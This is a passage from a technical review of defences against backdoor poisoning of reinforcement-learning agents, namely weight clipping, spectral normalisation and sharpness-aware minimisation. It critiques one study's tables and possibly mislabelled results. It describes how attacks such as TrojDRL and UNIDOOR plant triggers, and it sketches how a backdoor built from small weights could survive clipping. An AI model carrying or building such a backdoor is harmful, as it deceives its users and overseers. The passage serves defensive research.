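- For the robots in post-training injection, a task-by-task table gives different baselines for TrojDRL and BadRL from those in the main table. Using its figures, the average ASR would be 0.159 rather than 0.178, and the average BTP would be 0.592 rather than 0.745.
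- In a test of BadRL with and without trigger optimisation, the row for weight clipping without optimisation has the same values as the main table's row for Shrink & Perturb. The main table's values for weight clipping are quite different, so one of the rows probably has the wrong label.

The second discrepancy is the most important. If the baseline BTP were 0.592, weight clipping (0.544) and spectral normalisation (0.565) would have reduced the robots' normal performance only slightly, and SAM's improvement to 0.814 would be much larger. That baseline would also roughly halve the interventions' average effect on BTP after training, and this effect is the best support for the claim that they matter more in that setting. The ASR results would change much less. None of these disagreements reverses the direction of the main post-training findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the third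 decimal place or on any single cell.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger agents. The networks were small and received short lists of numbers, not images. An agent that plays from a screen needs a much larger network, and its trigger might be a small patch of pixels instead of one impossible sensor reading. The learning algorithm may matter too. When Li and colleagues tested TrojDRL on Lunar Lander, its ASR was 0.34 with PPO, 0.13 with a related algorithm called TRPO, and 0.04 with a simpler one called A2C. With algorithms other than PPO, Ma and colleagues tested only layer normalisation and SAM, using one attack on the two multi-agent games, so their evidence on weight clipping and spectral normalisation comes entirely from small PPO agents.

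## Weight clipping

Weight clipping keeps every weight in a network within a fixed range. In the version that Elsayed and colleagues proposed, each layer's range depends on its starting weights. The trainer draws these at random between −s and s, where s is typically 1/√n for a layer with n inputs, and chooses a constant κ (kappa) that sets how far the weights may spread from there. Training then repeats two steps:

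1. Update the weights and biases from the latest data, as usual.
2. Set any weight or bias above κs to κs, and any below −κs to −κs.

In a layer with 64 inputs, s is 0.125, so κ = 3 gives a range of −0.375 to 0.375. If an update would move a weight from 0.37 to 0.41, clipping sets it to 0.375. Clipping leaves a weight of 0.2 unchanged.

Elsayed and colleagues tested weight clipping on simulated robots whose performance under PPO gradually collapses in long runs. With clipping, average performance over 30 runs kept improving. Each new policy stayed closer to the previous one, and fewer of the network's tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, were saturated, meaning stuck near either end of that range. The best κ ranged from 1 for Atari games to 20 in one image-classification test. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) tested κ values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on agents whose training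 levels change as they learn. A value of 2 worked best and clearly beat the baseline without clipping. Trainers therefore have reasons to clip weights even if they aren't concerned about backdoors.

### Similar methods

Several other methods have similar names or purposes, but all of them allow an individual weight to become large.

| Method | What it limits | How a weight can still become large |
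|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The size of one training update | Through many small updates |
| PPO's clipped objective | The incentive to change the policy much in one round | Over many rounds |
| Update clipping in federated learning | The change that one participant submits | Over many rounds |
| Activation clipping | The output of a unit | Freely, since the cap applies only to outputs |
| Weight decay | Nothing strictly; it pulls all weights towards zero | If training pushes harder the other way |

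In federated learning, many participants train one shared model and send their updates to a central server. A malicious participant may enlarge its update to override the others, so the defence in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) scales down any update above a set size. In *CRFL* (2021), Xie, Chen and colleagues instead limited the overall size of the model's weights and proved that the model's predictions withstand backdoors of limited magnitude. Their proof also relies on random noise added to the weights and on a vote among noisy copies of the finished model, so it does not cover weight clipping alone.

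Weight decay shrinks useful weights as well as harmful ones, so the network has to keep relearning what it loses. Clipping doesn't change weights that are already inside the range, which Elsayed and colleagues regard as its main advantage. For a defender this is a drawback, because a backdoor whose weights all lie inside the range is also left unchanged.

### The Lipschitz bound

Elsayed and colleagues proved that clipping limits a network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in its input. A network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Activation functions such as tanh have a constant of at most 1 and can be ignored. If we measure a change by adding up the absolute changes in all the numbers, a layer's constant is the largest column sum of its absolute weights. A column has m entries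 in a layer with m units, and no entry exceeds κs, so the sum is at most κsm. For a network with L layers,

Lipschitz constant ≤ κ^L × (s₁m₁) × (s₂m₂) × … × (s_L m_L).

This limit is very loose for the networks in the main study. The CartPole policy takes four numbers, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units and produces two outputs, one for each direction it can push the cart. If no weight exceeds 0.2, the limit is (64 × 0.2) × (64 × 0.2) × (2 × 0.2), or about 66. It would allow a change of 1 in one sensor reading to change the outputs by a total of 66, but a difference of only 4 between the two outputs makes the agent choose one action 98% of the time.

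A 64-by-64 layer in which every weight is 0.2 has a largest singular value of 12.8, so it can stretch an input almost 13-fold. With the initialisation that Ma and colleagues used, a layer of this size starts with a largest singular value of about 1.4.

*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) directly limits how much each layer can stretch its input. It periodically clips the layer's singular values to between 1/c and c. The researchers chose c = 4 for reinforcement learning, so just after a clip no layer can stretch an input more than fourfold. They designed the method to preserve plasticity and tested how well networks learn, so its effect on backdoors is unknown.

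### Do backdoors depend on large weights?

The argument for clipping is that a backdoor relies on a few unusually large weights, that clipping disables them, and that the agent can then relearn the real task more easily than it can rebuild the backdoor.

The evidence that backdoored agents have a few unusually large weights comes from Ma and colleagues' maps of one layer of the policy network. They concluded that the backdoor depends on few weights and is therefore more fragile than normal behaviour. Their broader measurements partly fit this conclusion, since the overall size of the weights varied about twice as widely under attack.

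But the maps show only that large weights appear alongside a backdoor. The direct test would be to set those weights to zero in a trained agent and see whether the trigger stops working while the agent otherwise performs normally.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, took backdoored networks that recognise handwritten digits and set to zero the weights in one layer that were far from the layer's average. In a small network, with 8 and 16 units in its two convolutional layers, removing between 18 and 38 weights cut attack success from over 99% to an average of 3.2%, and accuracy on normal images hardly changed. In a network with 20 and 50 units, the same treatment did not reduce attack success. Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger network had many spare units, so the backdoor could spread across them without any extreme weights. Zeroing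 the extreme weights usually worked in this network after they removed inactive units.

So the claim about large weights can be true of one network and false of a slightly bigger one trained on the same task. The study's agents have 64 units in each hidden layer and solve fairly simple tasks, so they may well have spare units too.

Wu and colleagues expected extreme weights because, if more units support the correct answer than the attacker's answer, the attacker needs either extreme weights or extreme inputs to outweigh them. They therefore also normalised the inputs. Many triggers in the reinforcement learning study are extreme inputs, which the attacker can use instead of large weights.

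Research on activation clipping offers related support, though it applies poorly here. *MM-BD* (2022) found that backdoors cause abnormally large outputs in some units of image classifiers, and it caps those outputs. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) chooses the caps to change the network's outputs on clean images as little as possible. The agents in the main study use tanh units, which already limit their outputs to between −1 and 1, but attacks on these agents still succeed.

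### A backdoor made of small weights

Clipping shrinks a large weight to the limit but doesn't remove it. If a backdoor relies on one weight of 1.0 and the limit is 0.2, five weights of 0.2 can have the same effect, provided their input units respond to the trigger in the same way.

One of the study's CartPole triggers sets the cart's speed reading to 100, and the target action is to push right. Suppose the clipping limit is 0.2 and the network receives the raw reading. A weight of 0.2 on that reading adds 20 to a first-layer unit's total, and tanh(20) is practically 1. Even a weight of 0.03 adds 3, and tanh(3) is 0.995. The trigger therefore saturates most of the first layer without unusual weights, whatever the pole is doing.

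Units in the second layer can detect this pattern, because each can add up 64 signals close to −1 or 1. Suppose ten of these units output a value near 1, and each adds 0.2 to the output for pushing right and subtracts 0.2 from the output for pushing left. Together they create a difference of 4 between the two outputs, so the agent pushes right 98% of the time unless other units counteract it. No weight in this backdoor exceeds 0.2, so clipping doesn't rule it out, although training might not find exactly this solution.

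Clipping should make triggers with smaller values harder to use. In MountainCar, one trigger sets the car's speed to 0.07, its normal maximum. With weights limited to 0.2, that speed contributes at most 0.014 to a first-layer unit, so later layers have to amplify it greatly. If the argument for clipping is right, clipping should weaken this backdoor far more than the CartPole one. It might also make MountainCar harder to learn, since the agent needs the same small speed readings to drive well. The study's main tables average these two tasks with Acrobot and Pendulum, so they don't show whether either effect occurs.

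A tighter clipping limit would filter out more of the backdoor but also clamp more clean weights. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) describes this trade-off in spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses.

### Rebuilding the backdoor

Clipping is applied during training, so the backdoor can return as long as the network keeps learning from poisoned experience. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed inactive units from their networks and then retrained the networks with the attacker still taking part. Retraining raised both accuracy and the attack's success rate, and setting the extreme weights to zero afterwards lowered the success rate again.

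Clipping therefore works only if the backdoor is harder to rebuild than the real task. Ma and colleagues believe it is easier, because a backdoor needs only a few weights, so the network can rebuild it quickly even under clipping. This is consistent with their remark that backdoors are fragile, since a backdoor can be both easy to break and easy to rebuild. But fast rebuilding undermines clipping as a defence, because the user cares whether the backdoor works when training ends.

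Clipping made backdoored agents' weights smaller on average, as intended, and was the only one of the study's seven interventions to do so. If the backdoors depended on large weights, attack success should have fallen sharply.

### Results

The table compares training with and without weight clipping, averaged over the four attacks.

| Attack setting and tasks | ASR without clipping | ASR with clipping | BTP without clipping | BTP with clipping |
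|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, simplest control | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.971 | 0.967 |
| From scratch, physics simulation | 0.608 | 0.587 | 0.965 | 0.984 |
| From scratch, simulated robots | 0.595 | 0.536 | 0.867 | 0.899 |
| After training, simplest control | 0.736 | 0.604 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| After training, physics simulation | 0.234 | 0.276 | 1.000 | 0.873 |
| After training, simulated robots | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.745 | 0.544 |

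In from-scratch poisoning, where an honest trainer can insist on clipping, it lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by only about 5%. UNIDOOR, the strongest attack in this setting, still succeeded on more than 80% of triggers in every group of tasks. Clipping did little harm to normal performance, so a trainer who already uses it for other reasons can reasonably keep it, but it adds very little protection.

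Ma and colleagues argue that clipping has little effect because the weights are still small during original training, so it changes few of them, and because the network quickly rebuilds whatever it loses. The first reason is doubtful. The main runs appear to have used a limit of 0.2, because their result for TrojDRL on the physics tasks matches the result for that limit in a separate test. With the study's initialisation, a typical weight in a 64-by-64 layer starts with a magnitude of about 0.18, and roughly a quarter of the weights start above 0.2. If the from-scratch runs used the same limit, clipping changed a large share of the weights at the first update. It is then more plausible that the network quickly rebuilt what it lost, or that the backdoor never needed the large weights.

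In post-training injection, where the attacker could switch clipping off, the average ASR fell by 17.46%. On the physics tasks, however, three of the four attacks became more successful. TrojDRL's ASR rose from 0.184 to 0.311, UNIDOOR's from 0.326 to 0.439 and BadRL's from 0.277 to 0.292. SleeperNets became less successful.

The reduction on the robots is also uneven. UNIDOOR's ASR fell from 0.264 to 0.034 and SleeperNets' from 0.099 to 0.002, but the ASR of TrojDRL, the most successful attack on finished robot agents, stayed at 0.344. BadRL was already failing. The agents performed much worse at their real tasks with clipping.

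Clipping can help a trained network learn something new, which may explain the increase on the physics tasks. When Elsayed and colleagues trained an image classifier on half its data and then on the rest, clipping the weights once in between significantly improved its final accuracy. An attacker who continues training a finished agent with clipping might get the same benefit. This doesn't explain why the other two groups showed a decrease, and the differences may partly be noise.

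The results for individual attacks help explain why normal performance falls. On the simplest tasks, BTP after injection with clipping was 0.988 for SleeperNets but between 0.812 and 0.855 for the other three attacks. On the physics tasks, it was 1.000 for SleeperNets and between 0.824 and 0.838 for the others. All four used the same kind of clipping, so clipping a finished agent does not by itself ruin its performance on these tasks. This supports the view of Ma and colleagues that the loss comes from clipping and the attack together. The cause remains unclear for the robots, where BTP was below 0.6 with every attack.

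### Does the limit matter?

Ma and colleagues repeated one experiment with five different limits. They used TrojDRL in post-training injection on the physics tasks.

| Largest weight allowed | ASR | BTP |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.184 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.281 | 0.909 |
| 0.2 | 0.311 | 0.832 |
| 0.3 | 0.238 | 0.897 |
| 0.4 | 0.249 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.892 |

The attack succeeded more often with clipping than without it at every clipping limit. Ma and colleagues still conclude that clipping "stably mitigates" backdoor attacks, because the agent's normal performance fell. This reasoning makes sense only from the attacker's point of view, since a drop in performance might reveal the backdoor. For the user, clipping makes the agent worse at its task and more likely to respond to the trigger.

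The attacker's results also weaken the conclusion. The *UNIDOOR* paper's combined score, the harmonic mean of ASR and BTP, is 0.31 without clipping and between 0.38 and 0.45 with it. The attack therefore improves at all five clipping limits, even after accounting for the loss of normal performance.

If backdoors depended on large weights, a tighter limit should also have reduced ASR more, but the two tightest limits had the highest ASRs. The results give no sign that tighter clipping helps defend against backdoors, though the spreads are too wide to show that it raises ASR.

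This test covers only one attack, on the group of tasks where clipping did worst. Of the five limits tested, 0.2 had the highest ASR and lowest BTP, so the main results on these tasks might have been somewhat better with another limit. The study also seems to have applied the same limit to every layer, whereas Elsayed and colleagues scale it to the layer. For CartPole's four inputs, their rule with κ = 3 would allow first-layer weights of up to 1.5. A looser limit like this might harm normal performance less, but it would also leave more room for a backdoor.

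### An unreliable comparison

Ma and colleagues also tested whether clipping works less well against BadRL when the attacker optimises the trigger. On the physics tasks, they report that clipping lowered ASR from 0.277 to 0.202 with ordinary triggers, but only from 0.326 to 0.281 with optimised ones. They conclude that optimising the trigger makes the attack more resistant to clipping.

The figures for ordinary triggers are probably mislabelled results for Shrink & Perturb. Their ASR is 0.681 on the simplest tasks and 0.202 on the physics tasks, whereas the main results for BadRL with clipping are 0.464 and 0.292.

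Replacing the published figures with the main results for clipping would reverse the conclusion on the physics tasks and strengthen it on the simplest tasks. On the physics tasks, clipping would raise the attack success rate by 0.015 with ordinary triggers and lower it by 0.045 with optimised ones, so optimisation would make the attack less resistant to clipping. On the simplest tasks, clipping would lower the success rate by 0.234 with ordinary triggers and leave it practically unchanged with optimised ones, so optimisation would make the attack more resistant.

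The figures for optimised triggers may also be mislabelled. They show a BTP of 1.000 on both groups of tasks, which matches Shrink & Perturb in the main results, where BadRL with clipping has 0.812 and 0.838. If they are mislabelled, the experiment contains no data on weight clipping. Until someone checks the figures against the original runs, the experiment cannot show whether a better trigger defeats clipping.

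## Spectral normalisation

Weight clipping limits weights one at a time, so a layer with many small weights can still stretch its input a great deal. Spectral normalisation limits the stretch itself. It replaces a layer's weight matrix W with

W ÷ σ(W),

where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W. The new matrix cannot lengthen any input, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1, a far tighter limit than clipping provides.

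Computing singular values exactly at every update would be slow, so trainers estimate the largest one by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a direction by W and by its transpose, which turns it towards the direction that W stretches most. Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1, and start from the direction (1, 0):

1. Multiply by W to get (2, 1), then divide by its length, 2.236, to get (0.894, 0.447).
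2. Multiply by the transpose of W to get (2.236, 1.789). The length of this vector, 2.86, is the estimate of the largest singular value.
3. Divide W by 2.86. The normalised matrix has rows (0.70, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.70).

Because the true value is 3, the normalised matrix can still stretch an input by about 5%. A second round of power iteration gives 2.998. Trainers often run a single round each time the network computes an output, starting from the direction the previous round reached. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so the estimate stays close to the true value.

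Three other methods have similar names but work differently. Spectral regularisation adds a penalty for large singular values to the training loss, so a layer can still stretch its input if that reduces the rest of the loss enough. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's signals separately for each input. Spectral-signature detection finds poisoned data and does not constrain the network. The defender finds the direction in which a trained network's representations of its training examples vary most, then discards the examples that lie unusually far along it.

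### How far a trigger must move the input

An agent with a fixed set of actions gives each action a score, called a logit, and favours the action with the highest one. Let m be the gap between the highest logit and the next, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole policy network. A trigger can change the preferred action only if it moves the input by at least

m ÷ (√2 × L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relationship to calculate how large a disturbance an image classifier can withstand, and a recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), credits them with it. The proof starts from the fact that moving the input by a distance d moves the logit vector by at most L × d. The smallest change to the logits that closes the gap lowers the highest by m/2 and raises the next by m/2, a distance of m/√2. Closing the gap therefore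 requires L × d to be at least m/√2.

Suppose L = 1 and the gap m = 2, so the agent picks its preferred action over the runner-up 88% of the time. The trigger then has to move the input by at least 1.41. In the main study, Ma and colleagues built their 47 trigger designs from 27 false readings. Of these readings, 18 have a magnitude above 1.41, including a cart speed of 100, a pole rotation speed of −100 and a reading of 28.27 in Acrobot. Smoothness does not rule out triggers this large, though they may still fail for other reasons.

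The simulated robots' networks output torques directly instead of logits, so a trigger of size d can move the torques by at most L × d. The robot triggers set one reading to 5 or −5, so with L = 1 they could move the torques by a distance of about 5. That is more than the √6 ≈ 2.45 needed to take all six of Half Cheetah's joints from rest to full torque.

The bound rules out the smallest triggers, but it would make some tasks hard to learn. The MountainCar trigger that sets the car's speed to its normal maximum of 0.07 changes the reading by at most 0.14. With L = 1, this changes the gap between two logits by at most √2 × 0.14 = 0.20, far too little to overcome a gap of 2. But real changes in speed, which the agent needs to detect, can't change the gap by more than 0.20 either. The agent could still drive well by always taking the action with the highest logit, however small the gap, but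 a small gap gives little protection against the trigger. Rescaling the inputs would not help, because it would enlarge the trigger too.

One trigger sets Lunar Lander's left-leg contact sensor to 0, which is already its value whenever that leg is off the ground. The trigger therefore usually leaves the observation unchanged, and an agent cannot treat identical observations differently, with or without spectral normalisation. Four of the nine Lunar Lander designs include this trigger.

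In any case, Ma and colleagues did not create the conditions for a useful bound. The layers' constants multiply, so guaranteeing L = 1 requires normalising every layer. When describing their setup, they apply spectral normalisation only at the first layer, though they later write of normalising each weight matrix. If the other two layers of a CartPole policy each had a largest singular value of 5, L could be as high as 25, and the guaranteed distance for a gap of 2 would shrink from 1.41 to 0.06.

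On its own, normalising the first layer does little against a large trigger. If the layer's largest singular value is 1, the 64 weights on CartPole's speed reading could each be 0.125. A false speed of 100 would then still saturate the whole layer, as it can under weight clipping.

Limiting L is also not enough for a working defence. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that a network with L = 1 may have gaps so small that its guarantees are worthless, so designers also have to train for large gaps. Ma and colleagues did not do this. Brau and colleagues also stress that the guarantee concerns stability, not correctness. If an agent strongly prefers the target action in a triggered state, the same guarantee means that small disturbances will not change this wrong choice. The argument also does not extend directly to agents built on transformers, because standard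 attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Smoother functions or better optimisation?

The case for spectral normalisation as a defence depends on it making agents respond more smoothly, but the best evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that this is not its main effect.

In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues trained agents on 54 Atari games to estimate the value of each action. Normalising only the layer before the output raised the average score of a standard agent from 358% to 720% of human level. It also raised a stronger agent's score from 779% to 1,073%, above the 855% of Rainbow, an agent that combines many algorithmic improvements.

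They then trained 2,400 agents on smaller versions of the games and measured how steeply each network's outputs changed with its input. Normalised networks were not reliably smoother, and some were less smooth than ordinary ones but still performed better. The relationship between smoothness and score varied from strong in Space Invaders to absent in Breakout. They recovered most of the benefit when they changed only the training updates to imitate the effect of normalisation, without constraining the network's function.

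This is possible because normalisation separates the size of a layer's weights from their direction. That changes the effective size of each training step, especially with Adam, the optimiser that Ma and colleagues also used. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (Rosca, 2023) reaches the same conclusion about optimisation, but Rosca also co-wrote the Atari study, so this is not independent confirmation.

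Normalising every layer, as the Lipschitz bound requires, made agents perform worse, so the version of the method that helps agents gives no useful guarantee. Gogianu and colleagues point out that good value estimates are often not smooth. In Pong, for example, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away but loses the point when it is close, though the two screens may look much alike. These agents learned values rather than PPO policies, but a policy also sometimes needs to switch actions abruptly.

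The Atari study also found that normalisation worked best on the layer with the most weights. In a CartPole policy, the first layer has 256 weights and the second has 4,096, so Ma and colleagues seem to have normalised one of the less promising layers.

If spectral normalisation weakens a backdoor, the reason could therefore be the changed training steps rather than smoothness. Training backdoored agents with the imitation updates instead would test this. If attack success fell as far as it does with spectral normalisation, smoothness would not be needed to explain the drop.

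### Lipschitz constants in defences for image classifiers

Smoothness has a better record as a way to find backdoors in trained image classifiers. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, suspected that constraining a whole network would be too strict, so they measured the sensitivity of each channel, roughly the convolutional equivalent of a single unit.

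Their method calculates an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant from the weights and removes any channel whose bound is unusually high for its layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the default cutoff is three standard deviations above the layer's average. Across seven attacks, average attack success fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. The method took about three seconds and needed no data.

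This success doesn't transfer easily to spectral normalisation, which doesn't single out suspicious units. It divides a whole weight matrix by one number, shrinking every unit's response by the same factor. A unit that was ten times as sensitive as its neighbours remains ten times as sensitive, and later layers can restore the lost scale.

Later researchers also doubt that sensitivity identifies backdoor channels precisely. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) reports that filters do not fall into two distinct clusters, so any threshold risks removing useful filters or keeping harmful ones. *MARS* (2025), which uses Lipschitz constants to defend federated learning, criticises channel pruning similarly and adds that its link to backdoors rests on an observed correlation. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*,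 Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods give poor estimates of how much a trigger changes each neuron. They instead look for the smallest shift in the network's last internal representation that would make it assign all normal images to one class. An unusually small shift suggests that the class is the attacker's target, and they then fine-tune the network to resist that shift.

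*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) comes closer to testing smoothness as a training-time defence. Granziol penalised image classifiers during training when small input changes strongly affected the loss. Larger penalties reduced attack success but always reduced accuracy on normal images. Training for longer recovered some of the lost fit to the training data, but the backdoor also recovered. The direct penalty therefore works better than spectral normalisation has been shown to work in reinforcement learning.

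Granziol's theory also suggests that a backdoor need not be steep. In a simplified mathematical model of wide networks, a poisoned example can control the output while leaving the function almost flat around the trigger. This happens when the network represents the triggered input as very close to the poisoned training examples. The function still has to change somewhere between normal and triggered inputs, but a large trigger puts them far enough apart for the change to be gradual.

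### Gradient alignment and effective rank

Ma and colleagues instead argue that spectral normalisation weakens backdoors by making the backdoor and the real task share the same parts of the network, so that further training on the task keeps disturbing the backdoor.

Their evidence comes from gradients. For each state, the gradient of the training loss gives the direction in which training on that state would change the weights. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two states, their normalised dot product is

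(g₁ · g₂) ÷ (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖).

A value of 1 means that the two states' gradients point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. At 0 the gradients are orthogonal, so a small training step for one state hardly affects the loss on the other. Ma and colleagues compared 64 states, one of which contained a trigger. The triggered state's gradient was nearly orthogonal to the others without normalisation, but the values approached 1 when normalisation was applied.

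They present this comparison as "a typical case", but one case is weak evidence for a general mechanism. Averages over all 47 backdoor designs would be much more informative, especially if runs with more closely aligned gradients also had lower attack success.

Even if alignment is common, it need not hurt the attacker, because when two gradients point the same way, training on the normal task can reinforce the backdoor. Ma and colleagues themselves use this possibility to explain why some combinations of methods strengthen backdoors. Alignment close to 1 is also puzzling if the two states call for different actions, because a step towards one action would also have to be a step towards the other.

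Their second piece of evidence is effective rank, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its stretching over different directions. To calculate it, divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The matrix in the power-iteration example has singular values 3 and 1, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank is 1.75. The effective rank would be 2 if the two singular values were equal and 1 if only one were non-zero.

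Backdoored agents with spectral normalisation had the highest effective rank on average. Ma and colleagues ranked the eight training settings from 1 (highest) to 8 in each scenario, and spectral normalisation averaged 1.81. They call the mechanism "representation space compression", which is an odd name because a higher effective rank means that the layer uses its directions more evenly. The name makes sense only if it refers to the size of the layer's outputs.

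They also write that dividing by the largest singular value makes the smaller ones relatively more important, but the division shrinks them all by the same factor. In the example, singular values of 3 and 1 become 1 and 0.33, and the effective rank stays at 1.75. They measured effective rank in the second-to-last layer, which is not the first layer in any of their policy networks. If they normalised only the first layer, the higher effective rank must have developed indirectly during training. That is quite possible and would fit the Atari evidence that the method mainly changes optimisation.

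### Effects on attack success and performance

The table compares training with and without spectral normalisation (SN), averaged over the four attacks.

| Attack setting and tasks | ASR without SN | ASR with SN | BTP without SN | BTP with SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, simplest control | 0.698 | 0.676 | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| From scratch, physics simulation | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
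| From scratch, simulated robots | 0.595 | 0.569 | 0.867 | 0.820 |
| After training, simplest control | 0.736 | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| After training, physics simulation | 0.234 | 0.243 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| After training, simulated robots | 0.178 | 0.157 | 0.745 | 0.565 |

In from-scratch poisoning, spectral normalisation reduced average attack success by about 5%, similar to weight clipping. The largest reduction was 0.075, on the physics tasks, but it is only 0.035 if calculated with the lower of the paper's two conflicting baselines for SleeperNets. On the robot tasks, SleeperNets' success rose from 0.493 to 0.584. UNIDOOR still succeeded on 70% to 81% of triggers in every group of tasks, so spectral normalisation gives an honest trainer little protection.

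In post-training injection, the average across all nine tasks, weighted equally, fell by 11.78%, from 0.438 to 0.387. About 90% of that reduction came from the four simplest tasks, where all four attacks became less successful. TrojDRL's score, for example, fell from 0.749 to 0.615.

This pattern is compatible with the smoothness argument. Eight of the nine false readings with a magnitude below 1.41 belong to the simplest tasks, and a smoother network should resist these small triggers best. But the simplest tasks also include the largest triggers in the study, and they differ from the other tasks in many ways. Separate results for small and large triggers would show whether smoothness matters.

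On the robots, spectral normalisation modestly reduced attack success on average, but it made one attack more successful. Success fell from 0.099 to 0.011 for SleeperNets and from 0.264 to 0.121 for UNIDOOR, while it rose from 0.344 to 0.490 for TrojDRL, which was already the most successful attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could end up worse off.

The robots' normal performance also dropped from 0.745 to 0.565. Competition from the backdoor seems an unlikely cause, because it should do little harm when the backdoor fails. BadRL almost never succeeded on these tasks, yet its agents lost the most, falling from 0.833 to 0.593. Normalising a network after it has started training may itself cause the loss, since it suddenly changes the size of the signals that later layers receive. Most of the loss might also be an artefact of the paper's inconsistent baselines.

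On the physics tasks, normalisation had no clear effect after training. The table gives the full results of the TrojDRL test for different numbers of power-iteration rounds.

| Rounds of power iteration | ASR | BTP |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 0.184 ± 0.101 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.233 ± 0.021 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.165 ± 0.020 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.195 ± 0.195 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.206 ± 0.113 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.191 ± 0.047 | 0.996 |

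The main results match the row for three rounds. Attack success stays around the baseline in every row, but the spreads vary almost tenfold. Two tasks would produce a result of 0.195 ± 0.195 if the attack succeeded on 39% of triggers in one and never in the other. With two rounds, the two tasks seem to have had similar rates, so the differences between rows are probably due to chance.

Ma and colleagues also tested normalisation against BadRL with optimised triggers. In this comparison, the figures for ordinary triggers agree with the main results, unlike those for weight clipping. On the simplest tasks, normalisation lowered attack success by 0.114 with ordinary triggers and by 0.081 with optimised ones. On the physics tasks, the reductions were 0.004 and 0.016. Optimising the trigger made the attack slightly more resistant to normalisation on the simplest tasks and slightly less resistant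 on the physics tasks, but both differences are far smaller than the reported spreads.

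## Sharpness-aware minimisation on poisoned training data

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the point at which training computes the gradient, to avoid places where a small change in the weights would raise the loss a lot. Unlike weight clipping and spectral normalisation, it doesn't restrict the network's weights.

Foret and colleagues define the sharpness of a loss L at weights w as

max L(w + e) − L(w),

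where the maximum is over all changes e of length at most ρ (rho), called the radius. Searching for the worst change at every update would be too slow, so SAM estimates it from the gradient g, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Move the weights uphill by ρg/‖g‖, a step of length ρ.
3. Compute a new gradient there.
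4. Return to the original weights and apply the new gradient to them.

Each update requires two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation. The exact derivative of this procedure has a further term, because the uphill step depends on the weights. Foret and colleagues dropped that term to save time, and when they restored it in an early experiment, the results got worse.

Suppose a network has only two weights, x and y, and the loss is 50x² + 0.5y², so it curves 100 times as strongly in x as in y. At x = 0.01 and y = 1 the gradient is (1, 1), so ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount. With ρ = 0.01, SAM uses the gradient at (0.0171, 1.0071), which is (1.71, 1.01). Its step in x is therefore 71% larger than in ordinary training, and its step in y is less than 1% larger. In a narrow valley these larger steps tend to overshoot the minimum, so training is more likely to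 leave the valley and settle in a wider one.

Ma and colleagues measure sharpness as the dominant eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In the example the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so the sharpness is 100. This measure fits the definition above at a minimum of the loss, where moving a distance ρ in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about λρ²/2. Ma and colleagues estimate the eigenvalue by power iteration, which finds the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, so the result can be negative if the loss curves downwards more strongly than upwards.

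### Gradient penalties and random weight noise

A gradient penalty adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss, which changes the training gradient from g to g + ρHg/‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. SAM has almost the same effect when ρ is small, since its uphill step of ρg/‖g‖ changes the gradient by about ρHg/‖g‖. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, however, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) found that gradient penalties helped image classifiers with smooth activation functions but harmed those with ReLU units, whose response has a sharp corner at zero. SAM worked with both. They attribute this difference to SAM comparing gradients at two points, whereas a penalty relies on second derivatives at a single point.

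Random weight noise shifts the weights in a random direction before each gradient calculation. Averaged over many updates, it penalises the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A CartPole policy has about 4,500 weights, so a typical random shift moves them only about 1.5% of its length along any one direction. If a backdoor made the loss sharp in just one direction, noise would barely penalise that sharpness, while SAM would penalise it strongly whenever the gradient pointed that way.

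### Sharpness-aware reinforcement learning in 2026

Two papers from 2026 use SAM in reinforcement learning for purposes unrelated to backdoors. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make agents explore more safely. The method computes the gradient at a nearby policy that performs worse, measuring the distance between policies by their action probabilities rather than their weights. Adding this to several existing algorithms improved safety, performance or both on four simulated control tasks.

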